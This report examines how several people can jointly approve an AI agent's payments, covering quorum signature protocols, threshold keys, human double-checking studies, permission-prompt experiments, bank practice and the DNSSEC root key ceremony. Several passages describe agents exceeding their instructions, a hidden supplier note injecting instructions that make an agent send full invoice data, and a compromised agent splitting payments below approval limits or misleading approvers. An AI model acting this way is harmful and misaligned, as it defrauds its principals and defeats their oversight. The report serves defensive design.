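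The system must refuse if any check fails or if it encounters anything it does not recognise. The coordinating server checks each approval as it arrives, so one invalid approval need not invalidate the whole set. The paying system repeats every check rather than relying on the server, and it accepts a completed set of approvals only once.

The time window limits how long an attacker has to compromise the remaining approvers after the first has signed. It also requires the approvers to be available at about the same time, which may be difficult if they live in different time zones. Ordered approval makes absence a bigger problem. Under an ordered two-of-three policy, the first two people on the roster must sign, and the third cannot stand in for either. If each approver independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable, an ordinary two-of-three policy fails 0.73% of the time, while the ordered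 version fails 9.75% of the time.

The approvals protect the money only if the system that moves it checks them. Schrock treats a deployment as weaker if only an intermediate program does the checking. For example, if the supplier agent holds an ordinary access token for a payment service, it can call the service directly and skip the approvers. The paying system must also get the policy and the approvers' public keys from a source it trusts. Otherwise an attacker could present their own key and a policy that requires only one approval.

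### The reverse-order flaw

A company may want ordered approvals because a later approver is supposed to review earlier decisions. The inspector general in the example should sign after the two officials have committed themselves. Schrock's July 2026 revision offered ordered trails, but they did not prove that one person had signed after another.

In the earlier revisions, each approver's context included a hash of the previous approver's context. But a context is only the document to be signed, so the server could write all three in advance. It could then request signatures from the inspector general first, the authorising official second and the programme officer last, and present the approvals in the expected order. The times in the contexts would not reveal this, because they are unverified and the server could make them increase as required.

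Revision 04 fixes this by having each context include a hash of the previous approver's complete approval, signature included. Nobody can produce the programme officer's signature in advance, so nobody can write the next context until the programme officer signs. If the programme officer signs again and the signature changes, the authorising official has to sign again too. Assuming the signature scheme and hash function are sound, this establishes the order of the signatures, but not what time anyone signed or whether the inspector general looked at the earlier approvals.

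All three people still had to sign despite the flaw, but it undermined any procedure that relied on the last approver being a reviewer. The stronger ordering that repairs the flaw is off by default, so companies have to turn it on. Without it, the software checks only the approvers' positions and the claimed times. Approvals signed under the old method cannot be upgraded, so the approvers would have to sign again.

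Schrock has versions of the checking software in three programming languages, and all three must give the same results on a shared set of test cases. However, the same team maintains them, and matching results would not reveal a mistake in the rule they all implement. An earlier formal analysis covered only a case with two approvers, and the repaired version has no formal proof yet.

### What a complete set of approvals leaves open

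Schrock states that EP-QUORUM, like the other ways of dividing control, cannot stop enough approvers from colluding or being coerced. The signatures would at least show whose keys approved the payment, which may deter some insiders.

The software also cannot verify that two names belong to two people. It relies on a directory that matches keys to approvers, and whoever runs the directory decides how carefully to check identities. An administrator who can enrol three invented approvers can give three approvals alone, so a company that wants three people to control payments also needs several people to control the directory.

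A valid signature does not show that the approver saw the right payment, understood it or consented freely. The approver's software is required to display the original record, but compromised software could skip this step. The result would be blind signing, in which people approve something whose real content they cannot read on the device. A malicious server could also try to show different approvers different descriptions. In an optional extension, the approver also signs a hash of the displayed text, but Schrock notes that this cannot prove that the text reached the screen.

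Another optional feature lets the agent explain why it is asking for approval. It picks one of six categories, such as the size of the action or its own uncertainty, and can add up to 280 characters of text. Every approver has to receive the same explanation, which stops the agent from giving them different reasons. But an agent following an attacker's instructions could mislead all of them with one well-written message, and adding more approvers would not remove that risk.

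Having more approvers may also make each one less careful, but testing this requires experiments rather than protocol design. Schrock restricts quorums to rare actions with serious consequences for this reason, and suggests recording how long each approver had the request open. An approval two seconds after opening would be evidence of rubber-stamping, although the server's own records of those times may be unreliable.

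### Other designs from 2026

*Agent Authenticator* relies on one approver but prompts them less often. The approver signs a mandate that sets an expiry date and lists the services an agent may use, the actions it may take and the actions that need fresh approval. A separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and checks every request against the mandate. Most requests go through without a prompt. When an action needs fresh approval, the program sends a summary to the approver's phone, and the approval covers only that action.

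This leaves one person in charge of both the limits and the exceptions. Ganesan says the design is not meant to handle an approver who knowingly approves harmful actions. A company could address this risk by requiring several people to sign the mandate. Mandates should change much less often than payments are made, so this would take less of the approvers' time than requiring a quorum for every payment.

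*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a protocol for an agent that needs someone's permission to continue after monitoring software has halted it. The software assembles evidence, including the cause of the halt and a hash of the agent's activity log. A person adds a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate, then signs the evidence and decision together to produce an Accountability Proof Block. In the *k*-of-*n* version, *k* people must sign the same evidence and decision. Changing the list of authorised people also requires a signed decision, which makes it harder for an administrator to add false approvers unnoticed.

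Fernandez tested the *k*-of-*n* version on 7,000 generated events, 1,000 for each of seven scenarios. The software accepted every set with enough valid signatures and rejected every set that had too few, included a forgery or counted one person twice. These results show that the program follows its rule, but the large number of events adds little evidence because each scenario repeats the same simple check 1,000 times. A test of reused approvals was more informative. The software accepted the same approval all 1,000 times when it checked only whether the approval was less than five minutes old, but accepted only the first use when it also kept a list of approvals it had already received.

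In another of Fernandez's experiments, a preset rule rather than a person decided the outcome of 1,800 halts, and each decision was signed under a single test identity named Alice. With the default settings, the rule resumed the agent all 1,800 times. With stricter settings, it resumed the agent 1,037 times, refused 727 times and recalibrated 36 times. The records passed verification just as a careful person's would have, and so would those of an employee who let a script approve requests with their key. Fernandez describes the design as a way to establish accountability, not to control access, since anyone with a valid key can sign a malicious decision.

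*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed token that records a person's authorisation as one agent passes a task to another. HDP stands for Human Delegation Provenance and is also an individual Internet-Draft. The token describes the task in ordinary language, lists limits such as the permitted tools, and lasts 24 hours by default. It therefore authorises a task rather than an exact payment. It only records the limits, so other software has to enforce them.

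Two people can jointly authorise a task in HDP by issuing tokens in turn, with the second token referring to the first. Dalugoda plans to add simultaneous *k*-of-*n* authorisation in version 0.2. The current method has a weakness similar to the one that Schrock repaired. The second token refers to the first by a random identifier rather than a hash of its signed contents, so someone could choose the identifier in advance, have the second person sign first, and fill in the first token afterwards. The checks that Dalugoda lists for joint authorisation also do not compare the two descriptions of the task, so the two people may have agreed to different things.

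In the ChainIT paper, Tacl and colleagues propose a wallet-based protocol that authorises an organisation's payment only if both its approval quorum and the wallet's signing threshold are met. For example, two officers might have to approve a payment, and any two of the three machines that hold shares of the wallet's key would have to sign it.

But the blockchain checks only the signature, so the officers' approval matters because the signing machines are supposed to refuse to sign without it. The machines match the payment's fingerprint and check for a short-lived, single-use authorisation. An attacker who fully controls two of the three machines can skip these checks and sign without either officer, so the approval is a separate requirement within an honest organisation but adds no protection against this attacker.

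Tacl and colleagues also limit the total an agent can spend, and reserve the money before authorising a payment. This covers a gap in rules that apply to each payment separately. Schrock's example policy is named for wires over $100,000. If that were the only limit, a compromised agent could divide $2.4 million into 25 wires of $96,000 without needing approval. A total limit would stop this, and ChainIT's rule that paying a new beneficiary requires a new decision might too. ChainIT cautions that not every component it describes is generally available.

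The evidence for all these designs is arguments, software tests and simulations, not records from organisations that use them. Arguments and tests can show that a forged approval will fail if the signature scheme is sound, or that a program rejects a duplicate. Close reading can find a mistake such as the reversible order. But a company can't learn from any of this how often its approvers would catch a bad payment, how long urgent payments would wait, or whether its administrators would set up the roster correctly.

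### When the agent holds one of the keys

EP-QUORUM does not count the agent as an approver, because whoever proposes an action cannot approve it. Threshold signatures and ordinary multisig accounts have no such rule, so any *k* shares or keys are enough, even if the agent holds one of them.

Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, lists the user's device, the agent's machine, a policy or approval service and a dedicated security module as possible holders of shares. The agent can prepare a transaction and contribute its own share, and the user can complete the signature from a phone. For availability, Algithami suggests a two-of-three threshold in preference to three-of-three. If the holders are the agent, the user's phone and an automated policy service, the pairs that can sign are:

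| Shares used | People who have to agree |
|---|---|
| Agent and phone | One |
| Phone and policy service | One |
| Agent and policy service | None |

If an agent holds one share in a two-of-three scheme and people hold the other two, only one person needs to agree when the agent takes part. In general, when *k* shares are required, each automated holder that takes part reduces the number of people needed by one, until it reaches zero. If an agent and an automated policy service each hold a share, a wallet described as having "two-of-three approval" may therefore make payments within the service's rules without any person approving them.

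Algithami also describes giving the policy service a veto by making it a required signer. Under a two-of-three scheme, the agent and the phone can sign without the policy service, so it has no veto. Requiring all three holders to sign gives both the person and the policy service a veto, but then the failure of any one holder blocks every payment.

An agent's machine may also be easier to compromise than a person's phone, since the agent reads text from strangers. Suppose the other two holders each have a 5% chance of losing their share to a thief within a year, as in the earlier example, and the agent's share has a chance *q*. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets two shares is

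*q* × 0.0975 + (1 − *q*) × 0.0025

The first part covers a thief who has the agent's share and needs either of the other two, and the second covers a thief who needs both.

| Chance that a thief gets the agent's share | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.73% |
| 20% | 2.15% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 9.75% |

At 50%, the scheme gives no more protection against theft than a single person with a 5% risk. Above that, it is worse, because the thief needs only one of two people. The calculation also leaves out deception. An attacker who controls the agent might not need to steal a second share if one person approves a false invoice.

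A company that wants two people to agree could raise the threshold to three-of-four, with one share for the agent and three for people. But if the agent is offline, all three people have to sign. It is usually simpler to let the agent propose payments without a share and require signatures from any two of three people, so that one can be absent. An agent's share is more useful when there is only one human holder, because a thief who steals that person's phone cannot spend the money with it alone.

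A designer can also require the agent's participation without counting it as one of the people. In a Schnorr scheme, the signing key can be the sum of two numbers. The agent holds one, and three people hold two-of-three shares of the other, so every signature needs the agent and two people. If the agent's number is lost and there is no backup, nobody can sign.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for jobs in which an agent needs a customer's money before anyone can judge the result, such as exchanging currency. If the customer uses an assistant agent, the assistant has to sign the release, along with either the customer or an underwriter that has agreed to cover certain losses. Hua, Peng and colleagues call this a two-of-three rule, but the customer and the underwriter cannot release the money without the assistant.

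The assistant and the underwriter can therefore release the money without the customer's approval at that moment. Before that, the customer must either pay the insurance premium for that job or, if there is no cover, sign a statement accepting the full risk. In one example, a customer pays a $0.20 premium on a $10 currency exchange, and the company carrying out the exchange puts up $1 as collateral. Paying the premium shows more than general consent because the payment is tied to the job's agreed terms, but the customer may never see the final request to release the money.

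An underwriter pays for covered losses, so it has a reason to be careful that an automated policy service lacks. That reason weakens as the collateral grows. If a $10,000 payment has a 5% chance of total loss, the underwriter's expected cost is $500 with no collateral, $50 with 90% collateral and nothing with full collateral. With full collateral, the customer would be repaid from the collateral, so the underwriter would have little financial reason to stop the payment. Hua and colleagues tested their standard only in a simulation, in which they set the rules for everyone's behavior and did not try to match real failure rates. The simulation therefore cannot show how often a real underwriter would refuse a payment that the customer would also have refused.

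## Experiments on whether a second approver catches errors and misconduct

A second approval makes a payment safer only if the second person would sometimes refuse what the first one accepts. Cryptography cannot show whether people do this, but researchers have studied it on hospital wards and in bribery games. In 2026, several teams also measured how carefully people review AI agents' actions.

### Double-checking medicines

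Children's hospitals have used double-checking for decades: a second nurse confirms a medicine before the first one gives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in one such hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

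The team distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and asking whether 5 ml is correct. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for 36 (1.0%).

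The required double-checks made no measurable difference to errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the true effect could be a useful reduction or none. The policy left the decision to the nurses for the other 1,577 doses, and they chose to double-check 416. The odds of an error were 0.71 times as high for the doses they double-checked as for those they didn't, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.95.

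Nurses who ask for a second opinion may already suspect a problem and tell their colleague where to look, which would explain why voluntary checks did better. Alternatively, careful nurses may both ask more often and make fewer mistakes. An observational study cannot separate these explanations, and 36 independent checks are too few to show whether checking independently helps.

Better evidence is scarce. Reviewers who searched the literature up to October 2018 found 13 relevant studies, rated only three of them as good, and found none that measured harm to patients. In one of the good studies, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. When policy required a double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% when it did not, and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 54%. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses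 may be more careful with insulin than with the sedative midazolam. Even with the double-check, nurses missed the wrong dose more often than the wrong drug, and a second approver might likewise notice an unfamiliar supplier but miss a wrong amount.

Other simulations show how checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, all 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but missed the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff detected or avoided a median of six of the eight planted problems, but completed a median of only one of the seven items in the formal double-check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons people skip checks.

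Two checkers may also rely on each other, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Qualitative studies in hospitals point to this problem, and to junior nurses' reluctance to correct senior ones, but do not measure how much either one reduces attention.

To check one of the supplier agent's payments independently, the second approver would look up the supplier's bank details in the company's own records and compare the amount with the invoice, before learning what the first approver decided. Schrock's ordered approvals make this harder, because an inspector general who signs last knows that two officials have already agreed. Independent checking also takes time. Even the mostly primed checks on the children's wards took an average of 6.4 minutes each, and at that rate a second check on 50 payments a day would take more than five hours.

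### Bribery and shared lies

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to take part in any decision. The reasoning is that a briber then has to win over both. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this in a game with 192 participants.

The same players stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, a player acting as briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or keep it and then decide whether to do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24, which came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to charity.

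In some groups, two officials decided jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they disagreed even after that, the choice that blocked the corrupt deal won, so either official could veto it.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with a single official. With two officials, they succeeded 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time. According to Schikora's analysis of the messages, the discussions were mostly about profit. Pairs were better than individuals at seeing that a favour now would bring larger bribes later.

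Schikora counted a deal as failed if the official rejected the bribe, but also if the official kept it and did nothing in return, so some of the single officials' better record came from cheating the briber rather than from honesty. The game also had no investigators or penalties, only the fixed cost of doing the favour. It is most relevant to approvers who deal with the same supplier repeatedly and can talk privately, and less relevant to a stranger who offers a bribe once.

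The effect also depends on whose decision requires two people to agree. When other researchers applied this rule to offering a bribe, it made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied pairs who could profit from lying together. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then rolled a die and reported a number. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but the 20 pairs in the main experiment reported matches 81.5% of the time. Another 36 people, who played both roles alone, reported matches 55% of the time.

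The study had 280 people take part in pairs, under seven payment rules. When B earned a fixed €1 whatever the dice showed, pairs reported a match in an average of 8.3 of 20 rounds, compared with 16.3 in the main experiment and the 3.3 expected from honest pairs. A repeat of both versions in the UK gave similar results.

One player's dishonesty also seemed to encourage the other's. In the main experiment, five A players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time, compared with only five of the other 15 B players.

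Player B resembles a second approver who sees the first one's answer and earns more by agreeing. A company can remove that reward by not tying the second approver's pay to whether payments go through, although some B players still lied when only their partner gained. The comparison is loose, because nobody asked B to check A's roll and B could not have done so. An approver who can see the invoice and has a duty to examine it might behave better.

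Pairs in the dice game lied more than groups usually do. A later analysis of many experiments on group dishonesty, described in Scientific American, found that groups took an average of 35.6% of the extra profit available through lying.

### How carefully people review agents' requests

Research on approving agents' actions has mostly tested one person at a time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command, though they may also reject a plan just to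 ask for changes.

A better test is whether people refuse requests they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

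This decline looks like habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that is usually harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

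*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on software warnings, which found similar behaviour. That research found that few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install software, and that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought. How well a warning works depends heavily on its design.

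Many people stop reviewing actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Users who see fewer prompts may still pay attention, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

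Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps approvers. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice data into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

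The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, divided them among four types of prompt, and had each person judge six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
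| The same facts, with a statement of the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the consequence statement explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver still had to compare this with the original instruction to send only totals. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement helped further, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points in its favour had an interval that included zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether or not they saw the statement.

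Half of the requests in this study were harmful, which probably kept people more alert than they would be at work. In Anthropic's test, which had one dangerous command in a long session, people refused harmful requests far less often. The tasks were too different to compare the refusal rates directly, but an approver who sees one false invoice a year may do worse than the participants in either study.

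In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Among these reviewers, 32.4% allowed a $25 airport lounge pass and 35.3% allowed access to private messages. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate, since 88.2% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight.

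Another group first chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. Setting these rules in advance reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people still approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter, which is a reason for caution about designs like Ganesan's, in which a signed mandate reduces the number of prompts. However, Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random, and a session of 18 actions is too short to test long-term fatigue.

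People notice even less when reviewing the agent is not their main job. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. The most effective warnings interrupted the task and were easy to verify. A payment prompt could meet both conditions by stopping the payment and linking directly to the supplier's verified bank details.

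### What a second approver of an agent would add

No published experiment appears to have compared one approver of an agent's actions with several. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. The results for single approvers can suggest how well several might do if each judged independently and as carefully as they would alone.

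| Bad requests that one approver refuses | Stopped if both of two people must approve | Stopped if any two of three can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (coding prompts, after 50 earlier ones) | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| 13.6% (coding prompts, all testers) | 25.4% | 5.0% |
| 45% (short description) | 69.8% | 42.5% |
| 75.8% (consequence statement) | 94.1% | 85.3% |

Two-of-three approval can be worse than a single approver because one refusal does not stop the payment. The other two people can still approve it. If each person refuses a share *c* of bad requests, the chance that at least two of three refuse is

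3*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³

This is greater than *c* only when *c* is above 50%. A company that uses two-of-three approval so that one person can be absent should therefore treat a refusal differently from an absence. If any refusal pauses the payment until the approvers have discussed it, one attentive person can stop a fraud, but one person can also delay a legitimate payment.

Diffusion of responsibility could remove the benefit of requiring two approvals. A person who refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands when working alone might refuse only 7% with a colleague to rely on. Together, two such people would stop about as many dangerous commands as one person working alone.

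Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands, so its experiment shows how much human and automated review overlap. The check blocked 937 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 800 more than human review alone but only six more than the check alone.

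That result applies to dangerous coding commands and to testers who were reviewing routine work. An automated check may not detect that a supplier's new bank details are false, while an employee can phone the supplier to confirm them. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

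One way to guard against misleading explanations from the agent is to withhold them from the approver. Anthropic's automated check receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes, not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When the company tried including the explanations and tool output, the check became worse at catching actions that went too far.

Approvers of payments could similarly use a screen that takes its facts from company records instead of the agent's description. Hossain and colleagues built their consequence statements this way, from a log that the agent could not edit. In a separate test, their software detected 89.2% of 120 harmful actions. For the other 10.8%, the screen would show no sign of the problem to any approver, however many the policy required.

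## How banks, the internet's root key and election trustees divide custody

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. Banks, the operators of the internet's root key and election organisers have divided custody for years, and some have kept detailed records of how it went.

### Payments and card keys

Many bank vaults have two locks, with a different employee holding the key to each. Banks divide transfers in a similar way, so that one person, often called the maker, enters a payment and another, the checker, releases it. The maker types in the payee, account number and amount, and the software holds the payment as pending. The checker logs in separately, compares the payment with the invoice, and releases or rejects it. The software blocks the login that entered the payment from releasing it.

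Companies usually add approval limits by amount. One might let a single checker release payments up to $10,000, require two checkers up to $250,000, and add a senior executive above that. This reserves the most careful review for the payments on which the company could lose the most money. Well-run companies also stop the person who edits a supplier's bank details from releasing payments to that supplier, and they require two people to add a user or raise a limit, so that one administrator acting alone cannot create a fake second approver.

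Some payment software makes the checker retype the amount and currency instead of reviewing what the maker entered. This is closer to independent checking, which nurses in the children's hospital almost never did.

The supplier agent could take the maker's place without any new cryptography. It would enter payments under a login that cannot release them, and an employee would release them as before.

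Banks have worked this way for decades but publish little about how often a checker stops a bad payment. The public mostly hears about failures, such as Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020, which had every required approval.

Banks and card processors also divide the cryptographic keys that protect card data. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the major card companies impose on businesses that handle card data, requires split knowledge and dual control when staff manage unencrypted keys by hand. Split knowledge means that each person knows only their own component of the key, which tells them nothing about the whole. Dual control means that nobody can carry out the operation alone. A safe with two locks, each opened by a different person, provides dual control. It doesn't provide split knowledge if the whole key is written on a sheet of paper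 inside, because both people can read it once the door is open.

PCI DSS does not accept a key that has been cut in two. A person with half of a 128-bit key has to guess only the other 64 bits, which leaves about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. A common method instead uses two components, each as long as the key. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, compares the components bit by bit and writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. The components 0110 and 1101 give the key 1011. Someone who knows only 0110 cannot rule out any of the 16 possible keys, because each key could be produced by exactly one second component.

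To load a key, the first custodian enters a component, and the second enters another without seeing the first component. The HSM combines them and displays a short check value, which the custodians compare with the expected value. The HSM needs every component, so losing one locks the company out unless it has a sealed spare.

Custodians enter their separate parts of a key into a hardware security module (HSM) only when they install or replace the key. The HSM then uses the key for every card transaction with nobody present. The card industry therefore requires two people to control the key, but not to approve each purchase. Assessors check whether companies follow the industry's standard, but their reports are usually private, so outsiders cannot tell how often splitting a key has stopped a thief.

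### A root key ceremony

The internet's root signing key has a much better public record. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check the answers. The chain of signatures starts with the root key signing key, which ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates domain names, manages through its IANA department. This key signs only a short list of other keys. One of these belongs to the company Verisign, which uses it to sign the root zone, the directory at the top of the DNS.

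About four times a year, people meet at one of two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia, to use the root key. A routine ceremony works like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter. CircleID (2023) explains that each quarter has nine slots of about ten days.
2. Staff open two safes. One contains the HSMs that store the root key. The other contains deposit boxes, which volunteers called crypto officers unlock with their own metal keys to take out smartcards.
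3. Three of the site's seven crypto officers put their cards into the HSM one at a time. Three must stay in the room for as long as the HSM is active.
4. The administrator loads Verisign's file onto a special laptop and computes its hash. According to the hosting company Stackscale, Verisign confirms that the hash matches the file it sent.
5. The administrator types "Y", and the HSM signs the keys.
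6. Staff shut down the HSM, and the participants seal the equipment and cards in numbered tamper-evident bags and return them to the safes.

The ceremony takes a few hours. Schneier (2020), in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*, describes it as livestreamed, with everyone present checking each step. The officers are also witnesses. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they are asked to give feedback during the ceremony and attest to the wider internet community about how it went.

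Each HSM contains the whole root key, and the officers control access to it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations, with no affiliation to ICANN or Verisign. The same public document sets the PIN for every officer's card to 11223344. Anyone with three cards and an HSM could therefore activate the key, so its protection comes from the safes, seals and witnesses rather than from a secret the officers remember.

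Secret sharing protects the backups. IANA keeps encrypted copies of the root key at both sites, and seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts them. Any five shares are enough to rebuild that decryption key. IANA would need these volunteers only if it lost the working HSMs. Once a year, each volunteer must prove they still have their share, so IANA can discover a loss before an emergency. IANA starts its recovery procedures when two shares are lost, since the remaining five are still enough but leave no spares.

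On 11 February 2020, a broken lock, rather than a missing person, kept IANA staff from opening one of the safes in El Segundo during routine maintenance. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) postponed the next day's ceremony and said IANA might move it to Virginia, where it has a complete replica of the site. Some officers had already flown in. Specialists started work on the safe on 14 February, and Davies (2020) announced the next day that they had opened it and were fitting a new lock. The ceremony was due to start at midnight UTC, about three days late.

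Lowering the threshold from three of seven officers to two would not have helped, because either every officer's card or every HSM was behind the same lock. A second site and about six weeks to spare were more useful. The ceremony was to produce signatures for the quarter starting in April, and IANA said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that it expected no interruption to service.

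The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test, because the officers could not travel to the next ceremony, in April. The trade site Domain Incite reported that, without a successful ceremony, DNSSEC checks would start failing in July. IANA considered drilling open three deposit boxes, according to The Register (2020). Instead, four officers sent their keys to IANA, and staff used them at the ceremony (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*).

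The staff also produced nine months of signatures instead of three. IANA had added a rule for this to its policy on 7 April, 16 days before the ceremony. Under the rule, Verisign and IANA must both agree to the extra signatures, with approval from senior management, and IANA must withhold them until closer to when Verisign needs them.

This kept DNSSEC working but weakened the officers' independence, because staff of the organisation they were supposed to check held their keys for one ceremony. The officers' control was never absolute anyway, since IANA could drill into the boxes if it had to, though it would be difficult to do so secretly.

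The ceremonies have otherwise been quiet. Kolkman (2017), one of the Virginia officers, calls them "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*. But an officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, said the 57th was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists the ceremony of 12 August 2026 as completed and includes a recording, so anyone can check it for mistakes.

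Replacing the root key takes much longer than using it. ICANN published the current key in early 2025 so that computers around the world could add it to their trusted keys, and switched to it on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN reported that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of problems on some systems, according to a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027, about two years after publishing the new one.

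### What election trustees do in practice

In some electronic elections, software encrypts every vote, and several trustees hold the keys needed to decrypt the result. Dividing the keys protects secrecy, because no official can read individual votes alone. Outsiders can check the count without trusting the trustees.

In 2024, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, compared this theory with four documented cases:

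- **Estonia** used a single key inside an HSM, at least in an early version of its system. The HSM decrypted the votes after enough election officials had inserted their security devices.
- **UCLouvain**, a Belgian university, chose trustees from different groups of voters. They generated keys at a meeting, on laptops with no hard disks or network connections, using code short enough for outside experts to review on the spot.
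- **Switzerland's** postal service runs four of its key-holding computers on four different operating systems, so that a flaw in one is less likely to affect the rest. Separate expert teams run them, but all the teams seem to answer to Swiss Post. The cantons hold further keys.
- **Franklin County, Idaho**, gave ordinary citizens devices with the software already installed for an election in 2022 in which voters cast 113 ballots. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint. But the election administrator controlled the safe that stored the devices, and the same safe contained copies of the keys on USB drives.

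The Idaho trustees had little real control, because anyone who could open the safe could take the copies and avoid the fingerprint check. Benaloh and colleagues conclude that trustees in general tend to press the buttons they are told to, on equipment the organisers provide. If an organiser's software leaked the keys or decrypted extra votes, probably no one would notice.

Organisers also have a reason to weaken divided custody. If a volunteer loses a key and the count fails, voters will probably blame the organiser rather than the volunteer. The organiser may therefore be tempted to keep copies of every key, even without any wish to read the votes. A company that fears being locked out of its agent's wallet would face the same temptation.

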